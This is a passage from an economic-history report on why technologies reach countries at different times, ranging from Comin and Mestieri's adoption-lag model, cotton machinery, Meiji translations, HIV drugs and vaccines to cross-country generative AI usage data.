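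Comin and Mestieri's average adoption lags are 110 years for steam and motor ships, about 70 for railways, 47 for electricity and 6 for the internet. The electricity figure roughly agrees, and the steam figure could agree, depending on whether "steam" means ships or trains, but the internet figure is far off.

The most likely explanation is that the two figures are based on different definitions of "reaching" a country. An average lag of 6 years after 1983 puts the internet's arrival in 1989, when hardly anyone outside universities and laboratories used it. A lag of 20 years puts it in 2003, by which time internet cafés were common in many poor countries. Both figures can be right if the shorter one measures the time until first use and the longer one measures the time until a noticeable part of the population was online. Lags in computer adoption also depend on the measure used. Spain was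 13 years behind the United States in computers per person, although fast and slow adopters first used computers only about 6 years apart.

The 6-year average also depends on which countries it covers. It comes from the 42 countries for which the method gave a usable estimate, including rich ones. The average for lower-income countries alone would be higher, though probably not by 14 years, since even slow adopters lagged by only 9 years.

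The starting date can change the answer just as much. Fink and colleagues give solar power a lag of 56 years because they count from the silicon cell that Bell Labs made in 1954. They give electric cars a lag of 37 years, counting from a 1973 General Motors prototype. Both lags include decades when the technology was too expensive for almost everyone, even in rich countries. Solar power's lag would be much shorter if it were counted from the first affordable panel. Lags for two technologies are comparable only if they are measured between the same kinds of events.

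### How much of the income gap the model produces

To find out what the lags and intensities meant for incomes, Comin and Mestieri put them into a model of two economies, the West and the rest. In the model, the best available technology improves slowly until 1765, the year they use for James Watt's steam engine, and much faster after that. An economy's income grows in the long run by 0.2 percent a year at the old pace and by 2 percent at the new one.

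When technology improves slowly, adopting it late leaves a country only slightly poorer. An economy 42 years behind another is about 8 percent poorer if growth is 0.2 percent a year, but 57 percent poorer if growth is 2 percent. Faster technological progress could therefore open a large income gap between countries even if the delay stayed the same. In the model, growth takes off around 1830 in the West and around 1870 elsewhere.

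Comin and Mestieri ran the model several times, changing one thing at a time:

| What changes after the Industrial Revolution | Growth of the income ratio, 1820–2000 |
|---|---|
| Technology improves faster, but lags and intensity stay as they were | × 2.1 |
| Lags shrink as estimated, but intensity stays as it was | almost unchanged |
| Intensity diverges as estimated, but lags stay as they were | × 3.5 |
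| Both change as estimated | × 2.95 |
| Actual change, from Maddison's data | × 3.9 |

With both changes included, the model produces about 75 percent of the actual increase (2.95 divided by 3.9). It produces 80 percent of the actual difference in growth rates, with the West growing 0.60 percentage points a year faster than the rest in the model and 0.75 points faster in reality.

In the model, the ratio of incomes in richer countries to those in poorer ones had risen 32 percent by 1900. It rose 16 percent when countries differed only in when they adopted technologies, so late adoption accounts for half of the nineteenth-century divergence and lower use after adoption for the other half. In the twentieth century, shrinking adoption lags alone would have brought incomes closer together, so differences in how much countries used technologies account for all of the further divergence.

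"Half" here means half of the gap the model produced, which was smaller than the actual gap. Between 1820 and 1913, the West grew faster than the rest of the world by 0.58 percentage points a year according to Maddison, but by only 0.43 in the model. The model also has Western countries growing at 0.8 percent a year in that period, when they actually grew at 1.2 percent. Something other than these lags and intensities must have helped the West in the nineteenth century.

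The data on actual incomes are thin too. Comin and Mestieri had no 1820 income figure for 106 of 145 non-Western countries, so they used the median of the countries that had one. Growth in the model closely matches actual growth across regions, with a correlation of 0.99 before 1913 and 0.93 after. But this compares only five regions, and a low correlation would be hard to get when the two rich regions grew so much faster than the other three.

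Changing other assumptions has only a modest effect on the result. Comin and Mestieri tried a gradual Industrial Revolution, a single drop in intensity, and different splits between wholly new technologies and better versions of old ones. In every version, the income ratio grew by a factor of between 2.5 and 3.3. They also have to assume that their 25 technologies are typical of everything invented over two centuries, which nobody can check. The list leaves out rice varieties, management methods and vaccines, for example.

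The model fits worst at the end of the period, in 2000, when it still predicts that the rest of the world will grow about half a percentage point more slowly than the West. It predicts roughly equal growth rates only by 2100. In fact, poorer countries were growing faster than richer ones soon after 2000, at least for a while. Either intensity of use stopped diverging, or poor countries were growing for reasons that have little to do with these technologies, such as high prices for the raw materials they export.

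### Whether late adoption makes countries poor

Comin and Mestieri built their model so that technology affects income, so we can't learn from its close fit whether income also affects technology. There are good reasons to think that low income does delay adoption. Suppose a machine costs $3,000 a year to run and does the work of one person. It saves money where wages are $20,000 a year, but not where they are $1,000. If its cost halves every ten years, firms in the low-wage country will buy it about 16 years later, when it first saves them money. Latham-Proença derives a delay of this kind, but adds that the wage gap alone overstates it, because workers in poor countries often produce less per hour too. For example, an accountant in Malawi may earn a thirtieth of what one in Seattle earns, but also gets less done per hour.

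In the conference slides *Technology Diffusion*, Stokey (2018) makes the same argument about labour-saving machines. The slides also describe a study of 23 developed countries in which schooling, income per person and openness to trade all predicted earlier adoption. In an early paper also called *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2006) traced lags largely to low schooling and little trade. Schooling and trade could also raise income in other ways.

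Income could also affect intensity. Comin and Mestieri's main estimates assume that demand for a technology rises in step with GDP. If demand rises faster than GDP, poor countries will have few telephones for the size of their economies simply because they are poor, and the method will wrongly count this as low intensity. In the United States, Britain and France, they found that the use of technologies rose 16 to 20 percent with each 10 percent rise in income. When they allowed for this, the share of the divergence that their model produces fell from 75 to 67 percent.

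On this evidence, the reverse effect is real but isn't the main explanation. However, those three countries got richer partly because of new technology, so an estimate based on their history can't fully separate the effect of income on technology from the effect of technology on income.

A third possibility is that something else held back both technology and income, but a candidate is hard to find. To explain why intensity of use diverged between rich and poor countries, the factor must itself have diverged. Geography hardly changed in 200 years, and according to Comin and Mestieri the quality of institutions converged. They also looked for a change in the technologies themselves, but later inventions don't, for instance, need more capital than earlier ones, since railways were expensive and personal computers are cheap. They leave the question open.

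The twentieth century is the best evidence against the claim that countries stay poor mainly because they get technology late. Adoption delays shrank, but incomes diverged. According to the published summary of Comin and Mestieri's study, growing differences in how much countries used new technologies account "for the divergence during the twentieth century." The claim is more plausible for the nineteenth century, when delays were long and new technologies were far more productive than the old ones. Even then, the most plausible version is a loop in which poverty delayed adoption and the delay prolonged poverty.

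### Technology before 1500

One way to rule out present-day income as the cause of technology use is to look at the distant past. In *Was the Wealth of Nations determined in 1000 BC?*, Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) recorded which technologies people used in the territories of today's countries in 1000 BC, around AD 1, and in AD 1500. They covered 12 technologies for the first two dates and 24 for the last, across farming, industry, transport, communication and warfare. Each technology counts as 1 if it was present and 0 if it was absent. A country's score in each field is the average of these values, and its overall score is the average of its five field scores.

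In 1000 BC the average score was 0.66 in Europe, 0.58 in Asia, 0.36 in Africa, 0.24 in the Americas and 0.20 in Oceania. In 1500 it was 0.87 in Europe, 0.66 in Asia, 0.32 in Africa, 0.14 in the Americas and 0.12 in Oceania. The list of technologies changed between the two dates, so a lower score in 1500 doesn't mean that a continent lost technologies. The continents rank in the same order in both years, and the differences were already large when living standards differed much less than they do now.

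Technology in 1500 predicts present-day income better than technology at the two earlier dates, and Comin and colleagues describe that link as robust. They also find a robust link between technology at each date and technology at the next. The direct link from technology in 1000 BC to income today is weak. In the working-paper version, they wrote only that technology that old matters "in some plausible specifications". The study's title therefore overstates the results, and 1500 would have been a better date to use in it.

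They explain the persistence by supposing that people who already have many technologies can adopt new ones more easily. For example, a society with wheeled carts and writing would find it easier to adopt the next kind of vehicle or way of keeping records.

The results also depend on whether one tracks places or the ancestors of the people who now live there. In 1500 nobody in what is now the United States had most of the technologies on the list, but most Americans today descend from people who lived elsewhere. According to EconLog (2016), an economics blog, an early start in farming and political organisation predicts modern prosperity when it is measured by the ancestry of a country's population instead of its location. If the advantage moved with migrants, it must have consisted partly of things that people carry with them, such as skills and institutions. This is consistent with the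 idea that technology builds on technology, but also with some other inherited advantage that made people both inventive and rich. So the ancient data rule out present-day income as the cause of early technology, but they don't show that early technology is why some countries are richer today.

*Another, Simpler Look* challenges the idea that early advantages persist. It compares eight to eleven world regions over as much as ten thousand years, using city size, economic complexity and, where possible, income. The ranking of regions stays fairly stable for a time and then changes, so early advantages last, but not indefinitely. This is compatible with the finding of persistence since 1500, because those five centuries could be one of the stable periods.

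Well-known exceptions include China, which failed to capitalise on its early inventions, and the Islamic empire, which stagnated after early progress. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *How Nations Get Ahead*, such cases are too few to overturn the overall correlation. Comin, Easterly and Gong say that their results explain past patterns and do not predict the future, because technology now develops and spreads much faster than before.

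## Why particular technologies reached some countries early and others late

Comin and Mestieri's averages show how late most technologies arrived, but not why. Individual cases explain more, because one obstacle often stands out. Britain tried by law to keep cotton machines from leaving the country, Japanese engineers in 1870 had almost no technical writing in their own language, and a year of HIV treatment once cost more than the average African earned in a decade.

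### Cotton machinery

Britain opened the first modern cotton-spinning mill in 1771, and Parliament tried to stop other countries from copying it. A law of 1719 had already made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for jobs abroad. Later laws, most passed between 1750 and 1785, banned the export of tools and textile machines. During the wars with France that began in 1793, a recruiter risked a £500 fine and a year in prison, and an artisan who emigrated could lose his nationality and property.

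Other countries got spinning machines quickly anyway. According to *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (Clark, 1987), France had a spinning mill by 1778, the United States and Prussia by 1791, Russia by 1793 and Switzerland by 1794. India got its first in 1817, when a British trading firm shipped a steam-powered mill to Calcutta. These dates are much earlier than Comin and Mestieri's estimates, which put even fast adopters of mechanised spindles 58 years behind the invention. Either a country could have a few mills for decades before it had much of an industry, or Comin and Mestieri's method dates the arrival too late.

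The bans were hard to enforce. Smugglers took machines apart and shipped them under false descriptions, and nobody could stop a mechanic from carrying drawings or remembering how a machine worked. Port officials had no reliable way to tell a skilled artisan from a labourer. Foreign governments also paid for the technology. John Holker, a Lancashire man who had fled to France after fighting in a failed rebellion, brought over English workers and machines from the 1750s, and the French king made him a nobleman for it. About a thousand British artisans and manufacturers moved to France during the eighteenth century.

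British manufacturers disagreed about the bans too. Textile firms wanted to keep the machines from their competitors, while many machine-makers wanted to sell them. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) traces how the policy became increasingly contradictory. Parliament let artisans emigrate from 1824 but kept the ban on exporting machinery until 1843, so a mechanic could legally go to France and build a machine there that he could not legally export from Britain. In an 1826 debate (UK Parliament, *Exportation of machinery*), one speaker complained that a firm had been unable to fill £20,000 of foreign orders while skilled machine-makers were leaving to do the same work abroad. Officials could also license exports, and they refused only about a tenth of the 2,098 applications made between 1825 and 1843.

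Emigrants mattered so much because a machine was of little use without someone who knew how to run it. *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence* (Juhász and Steinwender, 2023) describes this "tacit" knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't fully write down, as a second barrier alongside the export ban. France and Prussia therefore did more than acquire machines. The French revolutionary government had technical books translated and paid some of the British mechanics who came. Prussia gave foreign machines to private firms and built model factories.

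### The same machines, very different output

By 1910 the bans had long ended, and mills from Bombay to Brazil were using machines made in Lancashire. Wages were far lower in most of these places than in Britain, and labour made up about 62 percent of the cost of turning cotton into cloth. Clark calculated that a Chinese mill as efficient as a British one would have earned at least 22 percent a year on its capital, compared with 8 percent in Britain. Yet in 1911 Britain still had 40 percent of the world's factory spindles and 81 percent of net exports of cotton yarn and cloth.

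Clark's explanation is that workers in low-wage countries looked after far fewer machines. The cost of getting a given amount of work done is the wage divided by the amount of machinery each worker minds:

| Around 1910 | Weekly wage | Machinery per worker (Britain = 100) | Labour cost of the same work (Britain = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England | $8.80 | 146 | 121 |
| Britain | $5.00 | 100 | 100 |
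| Germany | $3.80 | 63 | 121 |
| France | $3.70 | 54 | 136 |
| Japan | $0.80 | 26 | 62 |
| India | $0.78 | 25 | 64 |
| China | $0.54 | 24 | 46 |

A French worker earned 26 percent less than a British one but minded only about half as much machinery, so the same work cost 36 percent more in France. Chinese wages were about nine-tenths lower than British wages, but the labour needed for the same work was only about half as expensive. Once Clark allowed for these differences in how much machinery each worker minded, only China, India and Japan had costs below, equal to or very close to Britain's. They were also the only low-wage countries whose mills competed with British mills abroad.

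Clark found that output per machine was generally no higher in low-wage countries, so trying to get more out of each machine doesn't seem to explain why mills there hired extra people and had each worker mind so few machines. Even if Chinese mills had got 15 percent more from each machine, that would have justified only about a seventh of their extra workers.

Old equipment and poor management don't explain why mills in low-wage countries used more workers per machine either. These countries mostly bought new machines, and 27 of Bombay's 55 mill managers in 1895 were British. Inexperience is also a weak explanation. Mills in the American South were expanding almost as fast as China's and hired farm families who had never seen a factory, yet each worker tended more than five times as much machinery as a worker in China. Differences between the peoples themselves don't explain the gap, because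 Poles, Portuguese, Greeks and Italians made up more than a quarter of the workforce in the northern American mills, while mills in their home countries needed three to six times as many workers per machine.

Clark concluded that the cause was something in the local environment, which he called culture, but he admitted that his sources did not let him say what it was. Workers in several countries refused to tend more machines each. In Bombay in the 1920s, some told a visitor that this would be unfair when so many men had no work.

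That answer sounds more like a sensible response to unemployment than a product of culture. If jobs are scarce because the country is poor, poverty may have caused the low output as well as resulting from it. Clark may also have been too quick to dismiss management. The blog Under Development describes a much later experiment in which free management consulting raised productivity in Indian textile firms by 17 percent. Most firms had not adopted the recommended practices on their own. But that gain is small compared with the four-to-one gap between British and Indian workers in 1910.

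In *Productivity Differences* (2001), Daron Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti give another reason why the same technology can be worth less in a poor country. They argue that inventors design machines for workers in rich countries, because they can sell the machines and enforce their patents there. Rich countries have more skilled workers than poor ones, so the machines raise the output of skilled workers most.

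Suppose every worker produces 1 unit a day, and a new machine raises this to 3 for skilled workers and 1.2 for unskilled ones. In a country where 80 percent of workers are skilled, average output rises to 2.64. Where only 20 percent are skilled, it rises to 1.56. The two countries were equally productive and got the machine on the same day, but the first now produces 69 percent more per worker. If the machine had raised the output of unskilled workers more, the second country would now produce more per worker.

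Acemoglu and Zilibotti find that this mismatch between technologies and workers' skills could account for a large part of the differences in output per worker between countries. This explanation doesn't fit the cotton mills well, because most jobs there required hardly any schooling. It is more convincing for technologies like computers, which are most useful to people who can already read and calculate.

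### Technical books in Meiji Japan

Japan had no modern cotton mills until 1867. The founder of the first one had an English book on spinning but couldn't read English, and there was no adequate English–Japanese dictionary. He had the book translated into Dutch, which he could read, and that took a year.

Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) argue in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* that this was a general obstacle outside Western Europe. They searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that 84 percent of technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian, while only 71 books were in Arabic.

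Translating into Japanese was difficult because the language had no words for things like the telegraph. Translators had to invent them and all use the same ones. The government set up an office to solve this problem soon after American warships arrived in 1853. The office built new terms from Chinese characters that educated Japanese already knew. "Telegraph", for example, became *denshin*, or "electric message". The first dictionary came out in 1862, with only 200 copies, and a much larger one followed in 1871. The number of new Japanese words rose from about 100 a year to more than 1,000.

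Translations of technical books then rose from 8 in the three and a half centuries before 1860 to 608 by 1900. Private publishers had little reason to pay for them because a competitor could paraphrase a translation and sell it. Juhász and colleagues found that 74 percent of the translators they could identify from 1870 to 1885 were government employees. By 1890 there were more technical books in Japanese than in any language except English and French.

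Japanese industry began to grow quickly at about the same time. In 1883, fifteen years after the Meiji Restoration brought a reforming government to power, raw materials and other primary products still made up about 80 percent of Japan's exports. By 1896, manufactured goods had tripled their share of exports to around 60 percent.

Many things changed in Japan in those years, so the timing alone proves little. Juhász and colleagues compared industries. They collected technical manuals for each industry and measured how similar the wording was to that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Their measure, cosine similarity, treats each text as a list of word counts. It is 1 if two texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common. Textile manuals scored high because they describe spinning machines and steam engines, while charcoal manuals scored low. If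 a lack of books had held industries back, those with high scores should have gained most once the books were available.

When an industry's score was one standard deviation higher, its exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster between 1880 and 1910, and its productivity grew 1.2 points a year faster, which adds up to about 43 percent over thirty years. In Japan, the pattern appeared only from the 1890s onwards. Regions that spoke one of the four main technical languages showed a similar but smaller effect, and other regions showed none on average.

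Other changes of the 1880s could explain some of this. Japan's currency was tied to silver, which was losing value against gold, and this made Japanese exports cheaper. But that should have helped all exporters, and it can't easily explain why industries close to British patents did best. Cheap labour might have favoured textiles, but India and China also had cheap labour and didn't show the same pattern. It is harder to rule out other causes unique to Japan in those years, because it was the only country outside the West that translated on this scale. Juhász and colleagues call access to technical knowledge necessary but not sufficient.

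Japan also fits an older theory. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that industrialising late has advantages. A latecomer can install the best existing machines without paying to develop them, and has few old ones to scrap. The further behind it is, the bigger the possible jump. But it usually lacks things that earlier industrialisers had, such as private investors with enough capital, and has to find substitutes. In Germany large banks provided the capital, and in Russia the state did. Japan's government translators can be seen as another such substitute. Gerschenkron also warned that labour in poor countries is less cheap than it looks because reliable factory workers are scarce there, which is close to what Clark later found in the mills.

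For most of the last two centuries, the poorest countries did not grow fastest, so being behind is not enough for a country to catch up. In *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986), the economist Moses Abramovitz argued that a country can catch up quickly if it is "technologically backward but socially advanced". It needs what he called social capability, such as technical education, stable government, and banks and firms able to run large businesses. Meiji Japan built schools and universities and raised enough tax to pay for them. Egypt under Muhammad Ali and China in the later nineteenth century also tried to import Western technology, as Juhász and Steinwender note, but neither industrialised as Japan did.

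Social capability is easiest to recognise after a country has succeeded, which weakens it as an explanation. Abramovitz admitted that nobody knew how to measure it, and used years of schooling as a rough stand-in. The idea also explains little about colonies, which had almost no say over their own technology policy. Colonial rulers usually introduced new machinery only when it served their own interests, as when the Dutch built modern sugar factories in Java.

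### Electricity and mobile phones

Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In 2024, 655 million people still had no electricity, more than 560 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the *Tracking SDG 7* report (World Bank, 2026).

Sub-Saharan Africa has connected many people to electricity, but its population has grown by about as many. The number of people there without electricity was 565 million in 2010 and 563 million in 2024, according to *Sub-Saharan Africa now accounts for 86% of Global electricity access deficit* (Africa Sustainability Matters, 2026). Worldwide, 89 million people gained electricity in 2024, but the number without it fell by only 11.5 million, according to the energy-access organisation SEforALL (2026).

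The number of people without electricity in Africa barely changed between 2010 and 2024, but the rural number rose from 376 million to 447 million. The number in towns must therefore have fallen, from about 189 million to about 116 million. A power line to a village costs a lot, and a utility may never earn that money back from households that use a few light bulbs. Many families can't afford the connection fee or the wiring even when the line already runs past their house.

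Mobile phones spread much faster than landlines in sub-Saharan Africa. Under Development notes that fewer than one adult in fifty had a landline in much of the region, but mobile phones reached roughly half its adults within two decades. This is the standard example of leapfrogging.

A telephone company has to run a wire to each landline customer, but one mast can serve thousands of people with mobile phones, and a diesel generator can power it where there is no grid. Customers without a bank account or a credit record can buy airtime in advance in small amounts. In many African countries, private companies competed to sell mobile service, whereas a state monopoly had run the landlines, and people often waited years to get one.

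In Kenya, phones then let people skip bank branches too. In 2007 the phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, which lets people send money by text message and exchange it for cash at local shops. It worked on basic phones, and the central bank allowed it to start without a banking licence. In a 2016 study in the journal *Science*, the economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack compared areas where many M-Pesa agents had opened with areas that had fewer. They estimated that the service had lifted 194,000 households, about 2 percent of Kenyan households, out of poverty, and that households headed by women gained most.

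Milford Bateman, Maren Duvendack and Nicholas Loubere disputed that estimate in 2019. They argued, among other things, that Suri and Jack had ignored the many small businesses that fail and the debts people run up through their phones. M-Pesa attracted few users in South Africa, where more people already had bank accounts, and it closed there in 2016. This suggests that a new technology can spread more easily where an older one is missing, because it has less to compete with.

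Leapfrogging has limits even for phones. Under Development reports that 60 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa live within range of mobile internet but don't use it. For the poorest fifth, the cheapest internet-capable device costs about 99 percent of a month's income. A phone also needs electricity, though people can pay a shop with a generator to charge it.

Solar panels may let some villages skip the grid in the same way. The World Bank and its partners say off-grid solar and small local grids already serve hundreds of millions of people. But people lose little by skipping the landline, because a mobile phone does nearly everything a landline does and more. A household with one small solar panel can light a room and charge a phone, but it still lacks most of what a grid connection would provide, and the panel can't run a grain mill or a factory.

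### HIV drugs and COVID-19 vaccines

In 1996 doctors in rich countries began treating HIV with three drugs at once, and AIDS deaths in the United States fell by more than 40 percent the next year. The drugs cost at least $10,000 per patient per year, far more than they cost to make, mainly because the companies that sold them held patents and set prices for rich countries.

In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a three-drug combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 a year. It could do so because, until 2005, India granted patents only on ways of making medicines, not on the medicines themselves. Cipla also put all three drugs into one pill. No company could easily sell such a pill alone in rich countries, where different companies held the patents on the three drugs. The combined pill was much easier to prescribe and take in places with few doctors, so copying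 the technology also made it better suited to poor countries.

At the end of 2003, almost three years after Cipla's offer, still only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were on treatment, roughly 2 percent of those who needed it. Even $350 a year was more than many African governments could pay, and clinics also needed staff, tests and a steady supply of pills. Treatment spread quickly once donors paid for much of this, mainly through the Global Fund, set up in 2002, and the American programme PEPFAR, announced in 2003. By the end of 2005, about 800,000 people in the region were on treatment. Worldwide, 31.6 million of the 40.8 million people with HIV were on treatment at the end of 2024, according to UNAIDS, and the standard drugs now cost less than $45 a year.

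More recently, the delay has been much shorter when companies and donors planned ahead. Lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV infection, won approval in the United States in June 2025. Eswatini and Zambia received their first doses that November. The manufacturer, Gilead, had licensed generic producers before approval, and donors had already promised to buy doses for poorer countries.

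The main obstacle to getting COVID-19 vaccines was at first a country's place in the queue for doses. Britain gave the first dose of a fully tested vaccine outside a trial on 8 December 2020. Ghana received the first shipment from COVAX, the international scheme to share vaccines, eleven weeks later, on 24 February 2021. Measured by first arrival, as is usual, that is one of the shortest delays in history. But at the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three in four in high-income countries.

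Rich governments had ordered vaccines before anybody knew which ones would work. In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses from Pfizer and BioNTech. Canada signed contracts and options for roughly ten doses per inhabitant. COVAX had less money and got it later, so it was further back in the queue. It also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, whose exports India largely halted in spring 2021 because of its own outbreak. COVAX had aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 and managed about half that.

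Early vaccine orders paid for factories that later supplied poorer countries. But while supply was short, a dose given to a young adult in Canada could not go to a nurse in Ghana.

India and South Africa proposed suspending patents on COVID-19 vaccines in October 2020, but this probably would not have made much difference in 2021. Moderna also promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, yet it took until early 2022 for a South African company to make even a laboratory-scale copy of Moderna's vaccine. A chemist can work out how to make most HIV pills from their ingredients, but producing a new kind of vaccine safely depends much more on experience that only a few manufacturers have, as running a spinning mill once did.

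Delivery could also fail after the doses arrived. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sent 1.3 million of its first 1.7 million doses to other countries in 2021 because it could not use them before they expired.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception to the rule that rich countries get technology first. The United States tested the first bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union, Britain and France had tested their own by 1960. China tested one in 1964, when its average income was roughly a twentieth of America's. India carried out its first nuclear test in 1974, when most Indian households had no electricity. Pakistan followed in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Japan, West Germany, Canada, Sweden and most other rich countries never built one, although several could have.

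Secrecy and export controls slowed these programmes but did not stop them. China had Soviet help until about 1960. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had worked for a Dutch company, took home designs for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. North Korea based its plutonium reactor on a British model whose design was public. Much of the technology moved with people and drawings, as it had with cotton machines.

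A government can also build a nuclear bomb without developing the rest of the economy. It can put its best few thousand scientists and engineers on one project, buy or make what they need, and ignore the cost. It doesn't need to find customers or train workers in every town, as it would to electrify the country. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later Pakistan's prime minister, said in 1965 that if India built a bomb, Pakistan would match it even if its people had to eat grass.

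Rich countries that did not build nuclear weapons abstained for reasons that had little to do with ability. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), the political scientist Scott Sagan distinguishes three influences on the decision: threats from other states, domestic politics, and beliefs about what a respectable country does. Japan and West Germany had American protection, and most countries have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which all but five members promise not to acquire the bomb. Sweden worked on a bomb for about two decades before giving it up.

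When a government wants a technology badly enough, low income is a much weaker barrier than the averages suggest. But nuclear weapons are weak evidence about technologies that raise incomes, since building them did not make Pakistan rich and Japan has stayed rich without them.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

The first country to have a technology does not necessarily gain the most from it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country pulls ahead mainly by spreading a general-purpose technology widely through its economy, rather than by dominating the newest industry, as is commonly thought. This spread takes decades and depends more on training many ordinary engineers than on having a few brilliant inventors.

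Ding's best example is the period from 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain. Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, and many of the best scientists were European. But American firms used machine tools and interchangeable parts across many more industries, and American colleges trained many mechanical engineers. He sees a similar pattern in the late twentieth century, when Japan led in consumer electronics and for a time in memory chips, and many people expected its economy to overtake America's. It didn't, and Ding attributes this partly to American firms using computers more widely.

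This fits Comin and Mestieri's model, in which differences in use produced the twentieth-century divergence. It also fits the cotton industry, where most countries that copied Britain's mills early still couldn't compete with them more than a century later.

But Ding has only three main cases, the third being Britain's rise, and there are other explanations for them. In *The Origins of American Industrial Success* (1990), the economic historian Gavin Wright showed that American manufactured exports before the First World War relied heavily and increasingly on the country's minerals. On his account, cheap coal, iron ore, copper and oil explain much of the success that Ding credits to engineers. Japan's slowdown after 1990 followed the collapse of a huge property and stock market bubble. Wealth can also lead to wide use of a technology, as well as result from it.

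All of Ding's main contenders already had factories, universities and working governments. His argument helps explain why one of them did better than another, but it is less useful to a poor country that has too few engineers because it can't afford to train them.

### What went with short and long delays

Delays tended to be short when people could use a technology without building much around it and could buy it in small amounts, and mobile phones are the best example. Delays were long when someone had to build a network out to every user, as with electricity, or when sellers charged prices set for rich countries, as with HIV drugs before 2001.

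Legal barriers caused shorter delays when a technology was easy to copy. Britain could not keep spinning machines from France for even ten years, because a few people with drawings were enough to start a mill. Patents on HIV drugs delayed treatment for longer, but became much less effective once one country with a capable drug industry did not recognise them. A shortage of the product itself was much harder to get around. In 2021, nobody could smuggle or copy enough vaccine to replace the doses that rich countries had already bought.

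Know-how mattered most where people could not learn a technology from written instructions. Japanese industry grew quickly once engineers could read the manuals, but Japan also hired foreign experts and trained its own. Bombay's mills did not match British output even with a complete set of British machines and British managers. So the features that help a technology arrive early don't guarantee that people will use it much or well. Mobile internet now covers most Africans, but most of those within range do not use it.

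These cases are few, and the obstacle in each is unusually visible, so they can't show which obstacle has mattered most overall. They do show that a poor country can sometimes get a new technology without first becoming rich. Incomes in sub-Saharan Africa rose only modestly while HIV treatment went from reaching almost nobody to reaching millions of people. Treatment spread because the drugs became about 97 percent cheaper and somebody else paid for them. No comparable change has happened for rural electricity, and the number of Africans without electricity is almost the same as in 2010.

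## Who uses AI, country by country

People need only a device and an internet connection to use a chatbot, whereas a mobile network needs masts and a railway needs track. About two-thirds of the world's people were already online when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and chatbots reached nearly every country within three years. People in richer countries are still almost twice as likely to use chatbots, and the gap in how much they use them appears considerably larger.

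Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI, because they can see where their users are. Each company measures something different, so their figures often seem inconsistent.

### A short wait

AI tools reached more than 1.2 billion people in less than three years, spreading faster than the internet, the personal computer or the smartphone, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. Cambodia has the lowest rate in Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, but 5.1 percent of its working-age people used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or computer code) in the second half of 2025. The first Cambodian users must have started well before that, so generative AI probably arrived there within a year or two of ChatGPT's release at most, compared with an average lag of six years for the internet.

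The comparison slightly favors AI because chatbots run on phones, computers and networks that people already have. Much of the delay in poor countries came earlier, while they waited for that technology. Early use was also very low in the poorest places. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) cites an estimate that low-income countries accounted for less than 1 percent of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024, although nearly a tenth of the world's people live in them.

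### How many people use it

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product in a given period. It starts with usage data sent back by its software (telemetry) and adjusts for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. It compares a richer "Global North", which includes Japan, South Korea and Israel, with a poorer "Global South".

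The second-quarter figures below come from a September 2026 article about Microsoft's data on RYT9, a Thai news site.

| Share of working-age people using generative AI | North | South | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

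The gap between North and South grew in percentage points, which Microsoft calls a widening divide, but the ratio barely changed. Over the whole period, the share of people using AI rose by 17 percent in the North and 15 percent in the South. Between the last two quarters, it rose slightly faster in the South.

As with incomes, the comparison depends on whether we measure the ratio or the gap. Microsoft writes that adoption grew almost twice as fast in the North as in the South during the second half of 2025, but it is comparing gains in percentage points. The North already had about 1.75 times as many users per person, so it would have gained about 1.75 times as many points if both groups had grown by the same percentage. In percentage terms, the two therefore grew at close to the same rate.

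The South gained 0.8 points in the latest quarter. At that pace, it would need about four years to reach the North's present level, or possibly less if adoption speeds up, as it often does in the middle of an S-curve.

A country's AI use is only loosely related to its income. In the first quarter of 2026, the United Arab Emirates had the highest usage rate, at 70.1 percent, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The United States ranked 21st, at 31.3 percent, although American companies build most of the leading models. In late 2025, Jordan's usage rate was almost as high as that of the United States, and Vietnam, Colombia and South Africa had higher rates than Japan.

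Microsoft credits the Emirates' lead to its government, which appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and brought the technology into public services early. It also cites a survey in which about 67 percent of people there trusted AI, compared with 32 percent of Americans. Trust may help explain the lead, but people may also come to trust AI because they use it. The Emirates is a small, urban country where most working-age residents are foreigners who came for jobs, so a larger country that copied its policies might not get the same result.

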